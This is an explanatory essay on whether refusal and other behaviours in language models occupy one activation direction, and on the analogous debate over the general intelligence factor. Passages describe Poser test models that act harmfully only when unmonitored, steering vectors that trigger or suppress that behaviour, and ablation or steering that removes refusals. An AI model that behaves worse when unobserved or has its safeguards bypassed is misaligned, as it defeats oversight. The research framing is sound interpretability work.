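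This approach relies on well-matched pairs that differ mainly in the concept. Real pairs also differ in topic and wording, which adds further directions, and the researcher has to decide how many to keep. Linear artificial tomography, one of the weaker methods in the benchmark of 500 concepts, pairs activations at random, subtracts them, and keeps the direction in which the differences vary most. Its average AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.942 for the difference of means, so the largest source of variation was often not the concept.

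The third option is to use more than two groups. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) did this for concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. One of their methods computes the difference of means for every pair of members and takes the leading singular vectors of those differences. They steered four models with points sampled from the space each method found. Methods that used affine subspaces (lines, planes or higher-dimensional equivalents that need not pass through the origin) steered more reliably than methods that used one direction.

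Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the subspace's advantage over a single direction to its offset, the point around which it is centered, rather than to its extra dimensions. They set the offset to the average activation for the concept, while the single-direction methods had none. An improvement over a single direction is therefore not enough to show that a concept needs several.

Comparing several groups still depends on how the researcher labels the prompts. If one group mixes two kinds of refusal, its average hides the difference between them, as it would with two groups. Because of sampling noise, measured averages almost never fall exactly on a line, so $K$ groups will nearly always appear to give the full $K-1$ directions. A useful test is whether the second and later directions are larger than noise would produce. To apply this test to refusal, a researcher has to sort the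 refused prompts by kind before averaging them.

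## What steering and ablation show, and what they leave open

Before accepting a difference of means, researchers test it by adding it to the model's activations or removing it from them, and most directions would fail these tests. However, researchers usually score the model's behavior with a single number, so the tests themselves have a one-dimensional result built in.

### One score has one gradient

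In the refusal study, that number was the log-odds that the model opens its answer with a refusal. Let $s(x)$ be such a score, treated as a function of the activation $x$ at one layer and token position. Adding a small vector $v$ changes it by

$$s(x+v) - s(x) \approx \nabla s(x)^\top v = \lVert \nabla s(x) \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta .$$

The gradient $\nabla s(x)$ lists how fast the score changes along each coordinate, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and $v$. If $v$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the cosine is 0 and the score stays the same to first order. So near any activation with a nonzero gradient, moving along the gradient changes the score to first order, while moving along the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it does not. The same holds whether the score measures refusal or the probability of the word "Tuesday". Like the difference of means, the gradient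 is a single vector however many mechanisms the model has, because it adds up their contributions. Scoring the behavior with two numbers would give two gradients.

The gradient also doesn't determine a unique steering vector, because any two vectors with the same component along it have the same first-order effect. In the earlier example of a model that refuses when $a + b$ exceeds 1, the gradient points halfway between the two axes. Steering along $a$ alone works because the cosine between the $a$ axis and the gradient is 0.71.

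### What the gradient does not guarantee

Each prompt has its own gradient, and the gradients of different prompts need not point in similar directions. If the gradients of 100 prompts were all perpendicular, any vector would have a cosine of at most 0.1 with at least one of them, and so at most a tenth of the possible effect on that prompt. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals on nearly all of 100 new harmful requests with one direction per model. This suggests that the prompts' gradients have a large component in common, which is a discovery about the models.

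Vectors fitted to a single prompt are further evidence of such sharing. *Poser* is a set of test models, some of them trained to choose harmful actions in role-play scenarios only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors optimized on one harmless response from one of these models. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the test prompts where it normally behaved well, and subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where it normally behaved badly. But the vectors' success varied widely with the prompt used for training.

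A first-order effect must reverse when the vector is reversed, and this one mostly did. *Poser* had earlier tested a vector built from contrasting prompts and found that both adding and subtracting it led to harmful choices. That vector influenced behavior, but its two directions did not correspond to good and bad conduct.

Large pushes are another test, because the approximation is only reliable for small ones. Adding the full difference of means is a large push, and the score could level off or fall. In the 2024 study it rose enough to induce refusal, though only barely in one model. Agreement across layers is less surprising, because the residual stream is a running total, so a component that one layer writes persists unless a later layer cancels it.

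Successful ablation seems to provide the most evidence beyond the gradient, but the method also guarantees part of the result. Suppose the later layers computed the refusal score as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, $w^\top x + c$. Ablating the difference of means removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, so both groups would then have the same average score, however many kinds of refusal the model had. The near-total loss of refusals was not guaranteed, because real layers are not linear and an average doesn't determine the scores of individual prompts. That loss is good evidence that the later layers respond roughly linearly to this difference, but weaker evidence that the model has only one refusal mechanism.

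### How many perpendicular vectors can share one component

If several perpendicular vectors all produce the same behavior, they might still work through one direction $d$ that each of them partly contains. Geometry limits how many can. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let $d$ also have length 1. Then $d$ is the sum of its components along the $u_i$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to them all, so by Pythagoras's theorem

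$$1 = \lVert d \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (u_i^\top d)^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2 , \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i \le 1 .$$

If $m$ perpendicular vectors each have a cosine of at least $c$ with the same direction, then $m c^2 \le 1$, because the squared cosines sum to at most 1. For a cosine of 0.3, the limit is 11 vectors, since twelve would bring the sum to at least 1.08.

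In 2024, a researcher working with Qwen1.5 1.8B, a small chat model, started with a vector that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8, even if the prompt was a dangerous request it would normally refuse. The researcher then used gradient descent to search for a second vector that was perpendicular to the first but produced nearly the same activations at layer 16, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Most of the first 800 or so vectors made the model write code. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so these vectors span almost 40% of the space.

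The bound means that 800 perpendicular vectors cannot all have a cosine above $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$ with any one direction $d$. A shared direction is still possible because the vectors differed in length. The original had length 7 and the later ones about 20, and the later ones that the researcher shortened to 7 stopped producing code. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of about 0.7 along $d$, and the original would need a cosine of only 0.1 to match it. Readers commenting on the report proposed much the same explanation, that each long vector contains a small useful component and the rest of its length has little effect.

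A simple test of this explanation would be to count how many random vectors of length 20 make the model write code. In 2,048 dimensions, about one random vector in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with a given direction, which at length 20 means a component above 0.7 along that direction. If a component of 0.7 were enough, roughly 5% of the vectors should make the model write code.

Another result already counts against the simplest version of the one-dimensional explanation. Averaging 20 of the vectors preserves their average component along $d$ while much of the rest cancels, so the average should still produce code, but the model refused. It produced code again when the researcher scaled averages up to the length of the individual vectors, which also enlarged their component along $d$. A first-order account cannot explain why a component that was sufficient in a long vector was not sufficient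 in a short one.

The number of directions also depends on the layer. One reader found that the different vectors at layer 8 produced activations at layer 16 that pointed in almost the same direction, while random vectors did not. The search had optimized for this match, so it was expected, but it shows that the intervening layers can turn hundreds of perpendicular inputs into nearly one output. One could describe the same behavior as one-dimensional at layer 16 and as having hundreds of dimensions at layer 8. This doesn't show whether the model ever uses those hundreds of dimensions. To find out, the researcher suggested checking whether the vectors appear in the activations when the model writes code without steering. If they don't, they may only be artificial inputs that trigger the behavior.

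### Whether steering can identify a direction

A broader measure of behavior might seem to solve the problem, since a single score has so many equivalent vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem remains even when a researcher observes the model's entire output. Their argument uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that records how fast each output logit (the raw score for one possible next token) changes with each coordinate of the activation. If $o$ is the list of logits and $\alpha$ the steering strength, then to first order

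$$o(x + \alpha v) \approx o(x) + \alpha J v .$$

Adding a vector $v_0$ from the null space of $J$ to a steering vector $v$ does not change its first-order effect on the output, because $J v_0 = 0$ and so $J(v + v_0) = Jv$. If the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as $v$, and collecting more data about that effect cannot distinguish them.

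The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a language model has such a null space. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of activation coordinates, so $J$ has enough rows for every direction to affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect most of these effects to be negligible. As evidence, they measured how activations vary over 200 prompts and found at most 63 directions with variation above their threshold in Llama-3.1 8B and at most 139 in Qwen2.5 3B. But a direction along which activations never vary can still have a large effect on the output when someone pushes along it. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are also the ones with little effect on the output.

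Their experiments used the middle layer of the same two models and tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, steered the model, and had a separate classifier score the trait in its answers. They compared steering vectors using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

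They first compared $v$ with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random vector perpendicular to $v$. Over ten random vectors, the average difference was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. But $v_\perp$ had length 1, and the paper does not report the length of $v$. If $v$ had length 5, the sum would have a cosine of 0.98 with $v$, and almost any theory would predict similar results. In a further test with 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2, and the highest was 0.29. When they varied the topic and genre of the prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits, but Cohen's $d$ divides by the spread, so more spread should make a given difference look smaller.

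In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath do match the lengths, and their results suggest that perpendicular vectors substantially affect the model's output. They measured how far each change moved the next-token logits. Adding $v_\perp$ to $v$ moved them 0.54 to 0.84 times as far as steering itself did in Llama, and 0.85 to 1.05 times as far in Qwen. If $v_\perp$ lay in the null space, these ratios would be close to 0.

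They emphasize a different ratio, which compares the effect of adding $v_\perp$ with that of replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, which they interpret as showing that perpendicular changes disturb the model less. But the random vector is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so replacing $v$ with it moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding $v_\perp$ does. That difference in distance alone would give a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so distance doesn't fully explain them.

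These results are consistent if the perpendicular vector changes the output without systematically changing the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath make this point by comparing steering to a steady wind and the perpendicular part to turbulence. In that case, the vectors are equivalent only in their effect on the trait score, and the gradient of that single score explains the equivalence without a null space.

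The paper's other main experiment compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. Across the ten combinations of trait and model, the cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from -0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores they produced always differed by less than 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, but the scores differed by only 0.19. Both vectors may steer sentiment equally well. To first order, two vectors of equal length with a cosine of -0.54 can raise a score equally, but then each has a cosine of at most 0.48 with the gradient. Or neither vector may have done much, since two ineffective vectors would also produce similar scores. To tell which is true, we would need to know how far each vector moved the score from its unsteered value. The paper gives no effect size for this comparison, and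 it shows unsteered scores only in a plot, for the difference of means and its perturbed version.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares steering vectors computed from seven variations of the training prompts, such as adding an instruction or five worked examples. The tests used the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behavior and personality. Vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Averaged over the question sets, all seven variations shifted the model toward the target answer relative to no steering, and none clearly outperformed the rest. They also tended to succeed on the same behaviors, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of variations.

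On individual questions, the agreement was much weaker, and some variations were negatively correlated. For each variation, between 29% and 43% of the questions moved the wrong way. This may be because the vectors share a component along the average gradient, which gives them similar average effects, while their other components help on some questions and hurt on others. Still, these results suggest that more than one steering vector can work, and they are much better evidence for this than the comparison with principal components. Psychologists face a related problem with factor models, in which many different factors can fit the same test scores.

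### Several sufficient pathways

The ambiguity so far comes from measuring too little, but it can also arise when the model has more than one way to produce the behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are active and each would be enough on its own. The paper distinguishes it from underspecification, in which the data fit several explanations equally well. It recommends restricting the permitted explanations to address underspecification and using more targeted interventions to address overdetermination.

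For example, suppose a model refuses whenever either $a$ or $b$ exceeds 1, and harmful prompts raise both to 2. Adding enough of either one to a harmless prompt causes a refusal, so each direction is sufficient. Ablating $a$ leaves $b$ at 2, so the model still refuses, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that $a$ plays no part in refusal. Real models can also compensate actively. When Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled one component of a language model in a 2023 study, later components sometimes changed their output to make up for the loss. The researchers called this the hydra effect.

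Now suppose the researcher uses the difference of means. Harmful prompts raise both components together, so this direction points along the diagonal, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating it turns $(2,2)$ into $(0,0)$ and disables both mechanisms. The ablation results for refusal could therefore come from two independent mechanisms that the test prompts always activate together. Separating the two requires prompts or interventions that affect one without the other. Later searches found sets of refusal directions, called concept cones.

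### Directions that matter only during the intervention

An intervention can also create a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with activation patching, which replaces part of the activation on one input with the corresponding part from another. To patch along a unit vector $v$ from input $A$ into input $B$, one computes

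$$x_B' = x_B + (v^\top x_A - v^\top x_B)\, v .$$

Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is a network that copies a number $t$ through three hidden units. The units hold $(t, 0, t)$, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first varies with the input, but its output weight is 0, so it has no effect. They call the second unit dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

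Patching along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third unit, still works perfectly. If the original input is $t$ and the other input is $t'$, the patched units hold

$$\left( \tfrac{t+t'}{2},\ \tfrac{t'-t}{2},\ t \right),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \tfrac{t'-t}{2} + t = t'$. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers it into the second unit, where it reaches the output. Ablation gives an equally misleading result. Removing the component along $v$ leaves $(t/2, -t/2, t)$, and the output is 0 for every input, just as it would be after ablating the third unit. In this network, the mixed direction therefore passes both tests, although it contains none of the unit that normally carries the signal.

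Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which optimizes a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output, in this case making the model act as if the two names had switched places. They searched both the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP and the residual stream after that layer. The percentages below show how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

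| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | -8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, replacing the activation along one direction had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation had almost none. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. The MLP is especially prone to this problem because a matrix maps its 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. No such matrix discards most of the residual stream, and the learned direction there kept nearly all its effect. This is reassuring for the refusal direction, which also comes from the residual stream. The refusal direction is also a difference of means, which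 doesn't come from a search for maximum effect, although Arditi and colleagues did choose it from many candidates by their effects.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to calling these results illusions. They tested the third unit in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, by removing the disconnected part. Only 20% of the effect remained, so this test would reject the right answer.

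That figure depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened version. By the same calculation, the mixed direction keeps 40%, more than the correct one. If the vector is restored to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, both directions keep 100%, because only one direction in this tiny network feeds the output. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat arbitrary in the toy example, because rotating the hidden units would give the mixed direction the role of the third unit. They argue that this is not true in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

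The reply's objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues respond that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since the effects of several components may add up. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues optimized each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only insert the second fact's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

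Both sides accept that patching the direction in the MLP changes the output. They disagree about whether such an effect reveals hidden structure in the model or a pathway that only the patch creates. The most informative test of how the model normally produces a behavior is to compare patching the direction with patching the whole activation. If replacing the whole activation at a location barely changes the behavior, a direction there is unlikely to explain it, unless two effects there normally cancel.

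### Random directions and random networks

A common safeguard is to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with the gradient is typically about 1/64 or less. A vector with a cosine of 0.1 would therefore have at least six times the typical effect of a random vector, even though 99% of its squared length is orthogonal to the gradient. Beating random vectors shows that a vector is connected to the behavior, but not that it is the only such vector or even a particularly good one. In the discussion of the 800 code vectors, one reader reported that in GPT-2, random directions drawn to match the natural variation of activations had much more influence than uniformly random ones, which would make them a harder baseline to beat.

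A stronger safeguard is to run the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the supposed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights, where a probe on the activations predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in the review, and a probe can use that information.

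Other methods have similar problems. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A result should therefore exceed what the same method finds in randomized networks, not just chance. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

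*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways an explanation can fail, and the claim that one direction governs refusal is more vulnerable to some than to others. Estimation error means the result would change with other samples or settings, and the tests on new prompts give some protection against it. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. One sign of this is that, after ablation, the Llama-2 models still resisted most harmful requests when given their system prompt. Non-identifiability means incompatible explanations fit equally well, and successful steering and ablation don't rule this out. The last failure is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim, as when they find evidence that a direction exists and claim that it is the only one.

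A network with random weights is a poor control for ablating refusal, because it never refuses. A more useful control would keep the trained model but test a different behavior. One could choose an arbitrary score, such as the probability of opening an answer with a particular harmless phrase, and find prompts that make it high and prompts that make it low. The next steps would be to extract candidate vectors at every layer, select the best by the same rules used for refusal, and test it by addition and ablation. If most arbitrary behaviors passed as easily as refusal, the 2024 result would mainly reflect how language models respond to this procedure. If few did, refusal would be unusually close to one-dimensional.

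## How intelligence tests came to yield one general factor, and whether it is real

The dispute over the general factor of intelligence, or $g$, goes back to 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some psychologists think $g$ causes this pattern, while others think $g$ only summarizes it.

### Spearman's inference

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman began with 24 children at a village school. He measured how finely each child could distinguish pitches, lights and weights, and obtained three rankings of the children's intelligence from people who knew them. All nine correlations between a sensory measure and an intelligence ranking were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

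Measurement errors weaken correlations, so Spearman corrected for them. The rankings correlated with each other by 0.55 on average, and the sensory measures by 0.25. His correction gives

$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1.0 .$$

He concluded that whatever the three rankings had in common was identical to whatever the three senses had in common.

This correction assumes a single dimension. It treats the tests of pitch, light and weight as three error-prone measurements of one "General Discrimination", so it counts everything that distinguishes hearing from sight as error. Still, the result did not have to be 1, and Spearman got 0.86 when he compared what two Latin exercises shared with what two French exercises shared.

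At a second school, he compared four school subjects with pitch discrimination and musical talent:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations shrink in a nearly regular order down the columns and along the rows. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and a single common cause would produce it. Suppose a person's standardized score on test $i$ is

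$$x_i = \lambda_i g + s_i ,$$

where the loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $s_i$ is specific to that test and unrelated to everything else. The correlation between two tests is then $r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$, so any two columns of the table are proportional. Loadings of 0.96, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.65 reproduce all 15 correlations to within 0.06.

Spearman wrote that "thingness" has no place in strict natural science, but 14 pages later he concluded that "there really exists a something" that one could provisionally call general intelligence.

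### Why positive correlations guarantee a general component

Part of Spearman's result follows from algebra. The first principal component of a set of standardized scores is the weighted sum with the greatest variance, among all weights whose squares add up to 1. That variance is

$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij} .$$

If every correlation is positive, replacing negative weights with positive ones of the same size cannot lower any term, and it raises some terms if the signs were mixed. The best weights therefore all have the same sign, and every test correlates positively with the component. This holds for any positively correlated measurements, including ones unrelated to minds.

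For example, suppose that four tests all correlate 0.5 with each other:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R \begin{pmatrix} 1\\1\\1\\1 \end{pmatrix} = 2.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1\\1\\1\\1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component weights the tests equally and has a variance (its eigenvalue) of 2.5. The total variance is 4, so this component accounts for 62.5% of it. The other three account for 12.5% each.

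A single common cause produces this matrix if every test has a loading of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. $g$ then accounts for only 50% of the variance in each test. The component accounts for a larger share because it is a sum of test scores and so includes some of what is specific to each test.

A large first component is weak evidence for a common cause. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi generated a thousand random matrices of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance. He puts the typical figure for real intelligence tests at about a third.

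Algebra does not guarantee that scores on different tests correlate positively, but psychologists have found positive correlations in one set of tests after another. Nor does it guarantee Spearman's proportional pattern, which failed in larger and more varied collections of tests. Tests within some groups, such as verbal tests, correlated with each other more than $g$ could explain, so psychologists added factors for these groups and kept $g$ as the largest.

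### Thomson's bonds

Even a perfect proportional pattern would not have required a common cause. Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed this with dice. He defined ten "tests", each scored by adding up certain dice from a set of 145. Of these, 109 counted toward only one test, and the other 36 each counted toward two to five. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor, although no die counted toward more than half of the tests. Thomson estimated that it would take more than 1,000 pupils to distinguish his correlations from those of a true general factor.

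Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, which made the example look contrived. In later versions he left them to chance. Suppose the mind contains $N$ independent "bonds", which might be pieces of knowledge, skills or habits, and that each test draws at random on a fraction $p_i$ of them and adds up their strengths. Two tests then share about $p_i p_j N$ bonds. As Tredoux (2025) shows in *A Gaggle of g's*, their expected correlation is

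$$\frac{p_i p_j N}{\sqrt{p_i N}\sqrt{p_j N}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j} .$$

This has the same form as Spearman's $\lambda_i \lambda_j$, with $\lambda_i = \sqrt{p_i}$. If each of four tests draws on a random half of 1,000 bonds, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 bonds and correlate 0.5. The correlation matrix is the same as before, and so is its first component. All four tests share about 62 bonds. With ten tests, the expected number shared by all falls to about one, but the correlations stay at 0.5.

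Shalizi simulated a similar model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor described 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard statistical check of whether one factor is enough. Scores from real batteries such as the Wechsler scales fail that check, and he acknowledges that his simulated scores fit a single factor better than real ones do.

Tredoux objects that Thomson only renamed $g$. In his view, a bond that could contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, and the fraction $p_i$ is the test's loading in another form. The algebra partly supports him. The total of all the bonds has a correlation of $\sqrt{p_i}$ with test $i$, and after controlling for that total, the expected correlation between any two tests is zero. The total therefore has the same statistical relation to the scores as Spearman's $g$.

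But the bonds cause the scores, and the total is only the sum of the bonds. Training that strengthens one bond would improve scores only on the tests that use it, whereas an increase in Spearman's $g$ would improve scores on every test. The two theories thus predict the same correlations but different effects of interventions. In 1916 Thomson wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

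### Thurstone's rotation and Gould's charge of reification

In the 1930s Louis Thurstone extended factor analysis to several factors at once, which created another ambiguity. If $L$ is the matrix of loadings on uncorrelated factors, the model's correlations between different tests are the off-diagonal entries of $LL^\top$. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(LQ)(LQ)^\top = LQQ^\top L^\top = LL^\top ,$$

so the rotated factors fit exactly as well.

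For example, take two verbal and two spatial tests that correlate 0.65 within each pair and 0.33 across pairs. Three sets of factors reproduce these correlations:

| Factors | Loadings of verbal tests | Loadings of spatial tests | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, and verbal versus spatial | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.70, -0.40 | 0 |
| Verbal and spatial, uncorrelated | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0 |
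| Verbal and spatial, correlated | 0.81, 0 | 0, 0.81 | 0.51 |

The first description contains a general factor and the second does not, yet no correlation among the tests favors either.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould used this argument against $g$ in his book *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), asking how $g$ could be an entity if it was only one of many possible ways to place the axes. He used the word reification for the mistake of treating a mathematical factor as a thing with a place in the brain, and then ranking people by how much of it they have. He added that $g$ fits two opposite causal explanations equally well. Some people may do well on most tests because they were born with more ability, or because they had good schools, enough food and books at home.

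John Carroll (1995), a leading factor analyst, reviewed Gould's book in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* and replied that factor analysis does not imply this mistake. He described a factor as a source of variance, an abstraction like gravity or mass, and said that any claim that it causes something is a hypothesis for further research. He conceded that Spearman may have gone further, but attributed any such error to Spearman rather than to factor analysis.

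Carroll argues that some rotations of the axes are more informative than others, even when they fit equally well. Thurstone preferred axes that give each test high loadings on a few factors and loadings near zero on the rest, which he called simple structure. In the example, this rule selects the third description. Its two factors correlate 0.51, and that correlation can be attributed to a general factor one level up. Thurstone came to accept such a second-order $g$ in the 1940s. Carroll estimates that it typically makes up about half of the variance a test shares with other tests (51% in the example), whereas Gould dismissed it as a small percentage of the information in the scores.

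Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who defended $g$ and was one of Gould's main targets, replied in 1982. According to Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), an article hostile to Gould, Jensen accused him of misrepresenting his ideas and attacking positions that no intelligence researcher held. Jensen's more substantive argument for $g$ was that any large and varied set of tests yields nearly the same general factor.

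These replies largely answer the argument from rotation. The general factor disappears from the second description only because that description requires uncorrelated factors, and there is no reason to think that verbal and spatial abilities are uncorrelated. But the replies do not answer Thomson, because bonds can also produce a second-order general factor, and large batteries that draw on the same pool of bonds would yield nearly the same $g$. Carroll points out that factor analysis can recover a general factor from artificial data that contain one. Shalizi's simulation shows that it can also find one in data without a common cause, and how often this happens is the more important question.

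### Mutualism and process overlap

Psychologists took up Thomson's idea again in the 2000s. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn developed a modern version that competes with Spearman's model on existing data (*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, 2009). Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary then showed how to fit the model to test scores (*Measuring mental capacity*, 2013). They describe Thomson's and Spearman's models as "statistically indistinguishable" but say they imply radically different things about the brain.

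In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues had proposed a third explanation, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated in childhood and then help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for instance, and reading expands vocabulary. When growth ends, each ability has reached the level

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would have reached alone and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ contributes to it. If four abilities have independent values of $K_i$ with equal variance, and every $M_{ij}$ is 0.16, the adult abilities correlate 0.5. This produces the same four-test matrix again, without a common cause or shared bonds.

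Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. According to the theory, most tests require some general executive processes, such as directing attention and keeping information in mind, along with processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. Different tests require different but overlapping sets of executive processes, so their scores correlate even if there is no single process that every test requires.

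Strength in one of these kinds of process cannot make up for weakness in the other, whereas Thomson's bonds add up. Suppose a verbal problem requires an executive step that a person completes half the time and a verbal step that they complete nine times in ten. Their chance of solving it is 45%, and perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on many tests. Kovacs and Conway regard $g$ as a summary of the resulting correlations, not their cause.

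In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests separating these theories by the geometry of the scores instead of their correlations. With one factor, people's scores on many tests would lie along a line if measurement noise were removed, while thousands of bonds would let them spread in every direction. But Spearman also assumed a lasting specific ability for each test, which would spread the scores in every direction too, so the suggestion works only if whatever is specific to a test is noise.

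Training studies are more promising, because the theories make different predictions about what happens when one ability improves. Under mutualism, a lasting improvement during development should spread to other abilities, whereas under Spearman's model an improvement in a skill specific to one test should not. But psychologists cannot raise $g$ itself by a chosen amount and leave the rest of a person's mind unchanged.

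### What realism about a factor requires

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a psychologist who uses an unobserved variable to explain scores is committed to the view that the variable exists. Timo Freiesleben's *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) summarizes Borsboom's later account of measurement, in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the measured results.

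Spearman's $g$ would meet both conditions if his theory were true. The total of Thomson's bonds exists in the sense that one could calculate it, but it fails the second condition because it does not cause the scores. A mutualist's general factor also fails the second condition. Carroll's comparison with gravity therefore does not settle the matter, because physicists do use gravity to explain why things fall. If $g$ is only a convenient description, it cannot explain why someone who is good at Latin is also good at music.

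The 2003 paper adds that a factor found by comparing people explains, at most, how people differ, and it need not correspond to a mechanism within each person. The test scores also do not determine each person's value of $g$, a problem that Edwin Wilson and Louis Guttman identified.

A factor can also reflect a real cause that differs from its label. Ryan Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed many language models' scores on a collection of benchmark tasks. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which appeared to be mostly a proxy for the models' size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model described the data better. A realist could accept this factor as real, because size exists and affects the scores, but calling it general intelligence without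 further evidence would be a mistake.

### Method factors

Tests can also correlate because of how psychologists administer them. People who tend to agree with any statement score high on every questionnaire that gives points for agreeing, whatever its topic. Psychologists call such shared variance a method factor, and it can come from the wording, the response format or the person doing the rating.

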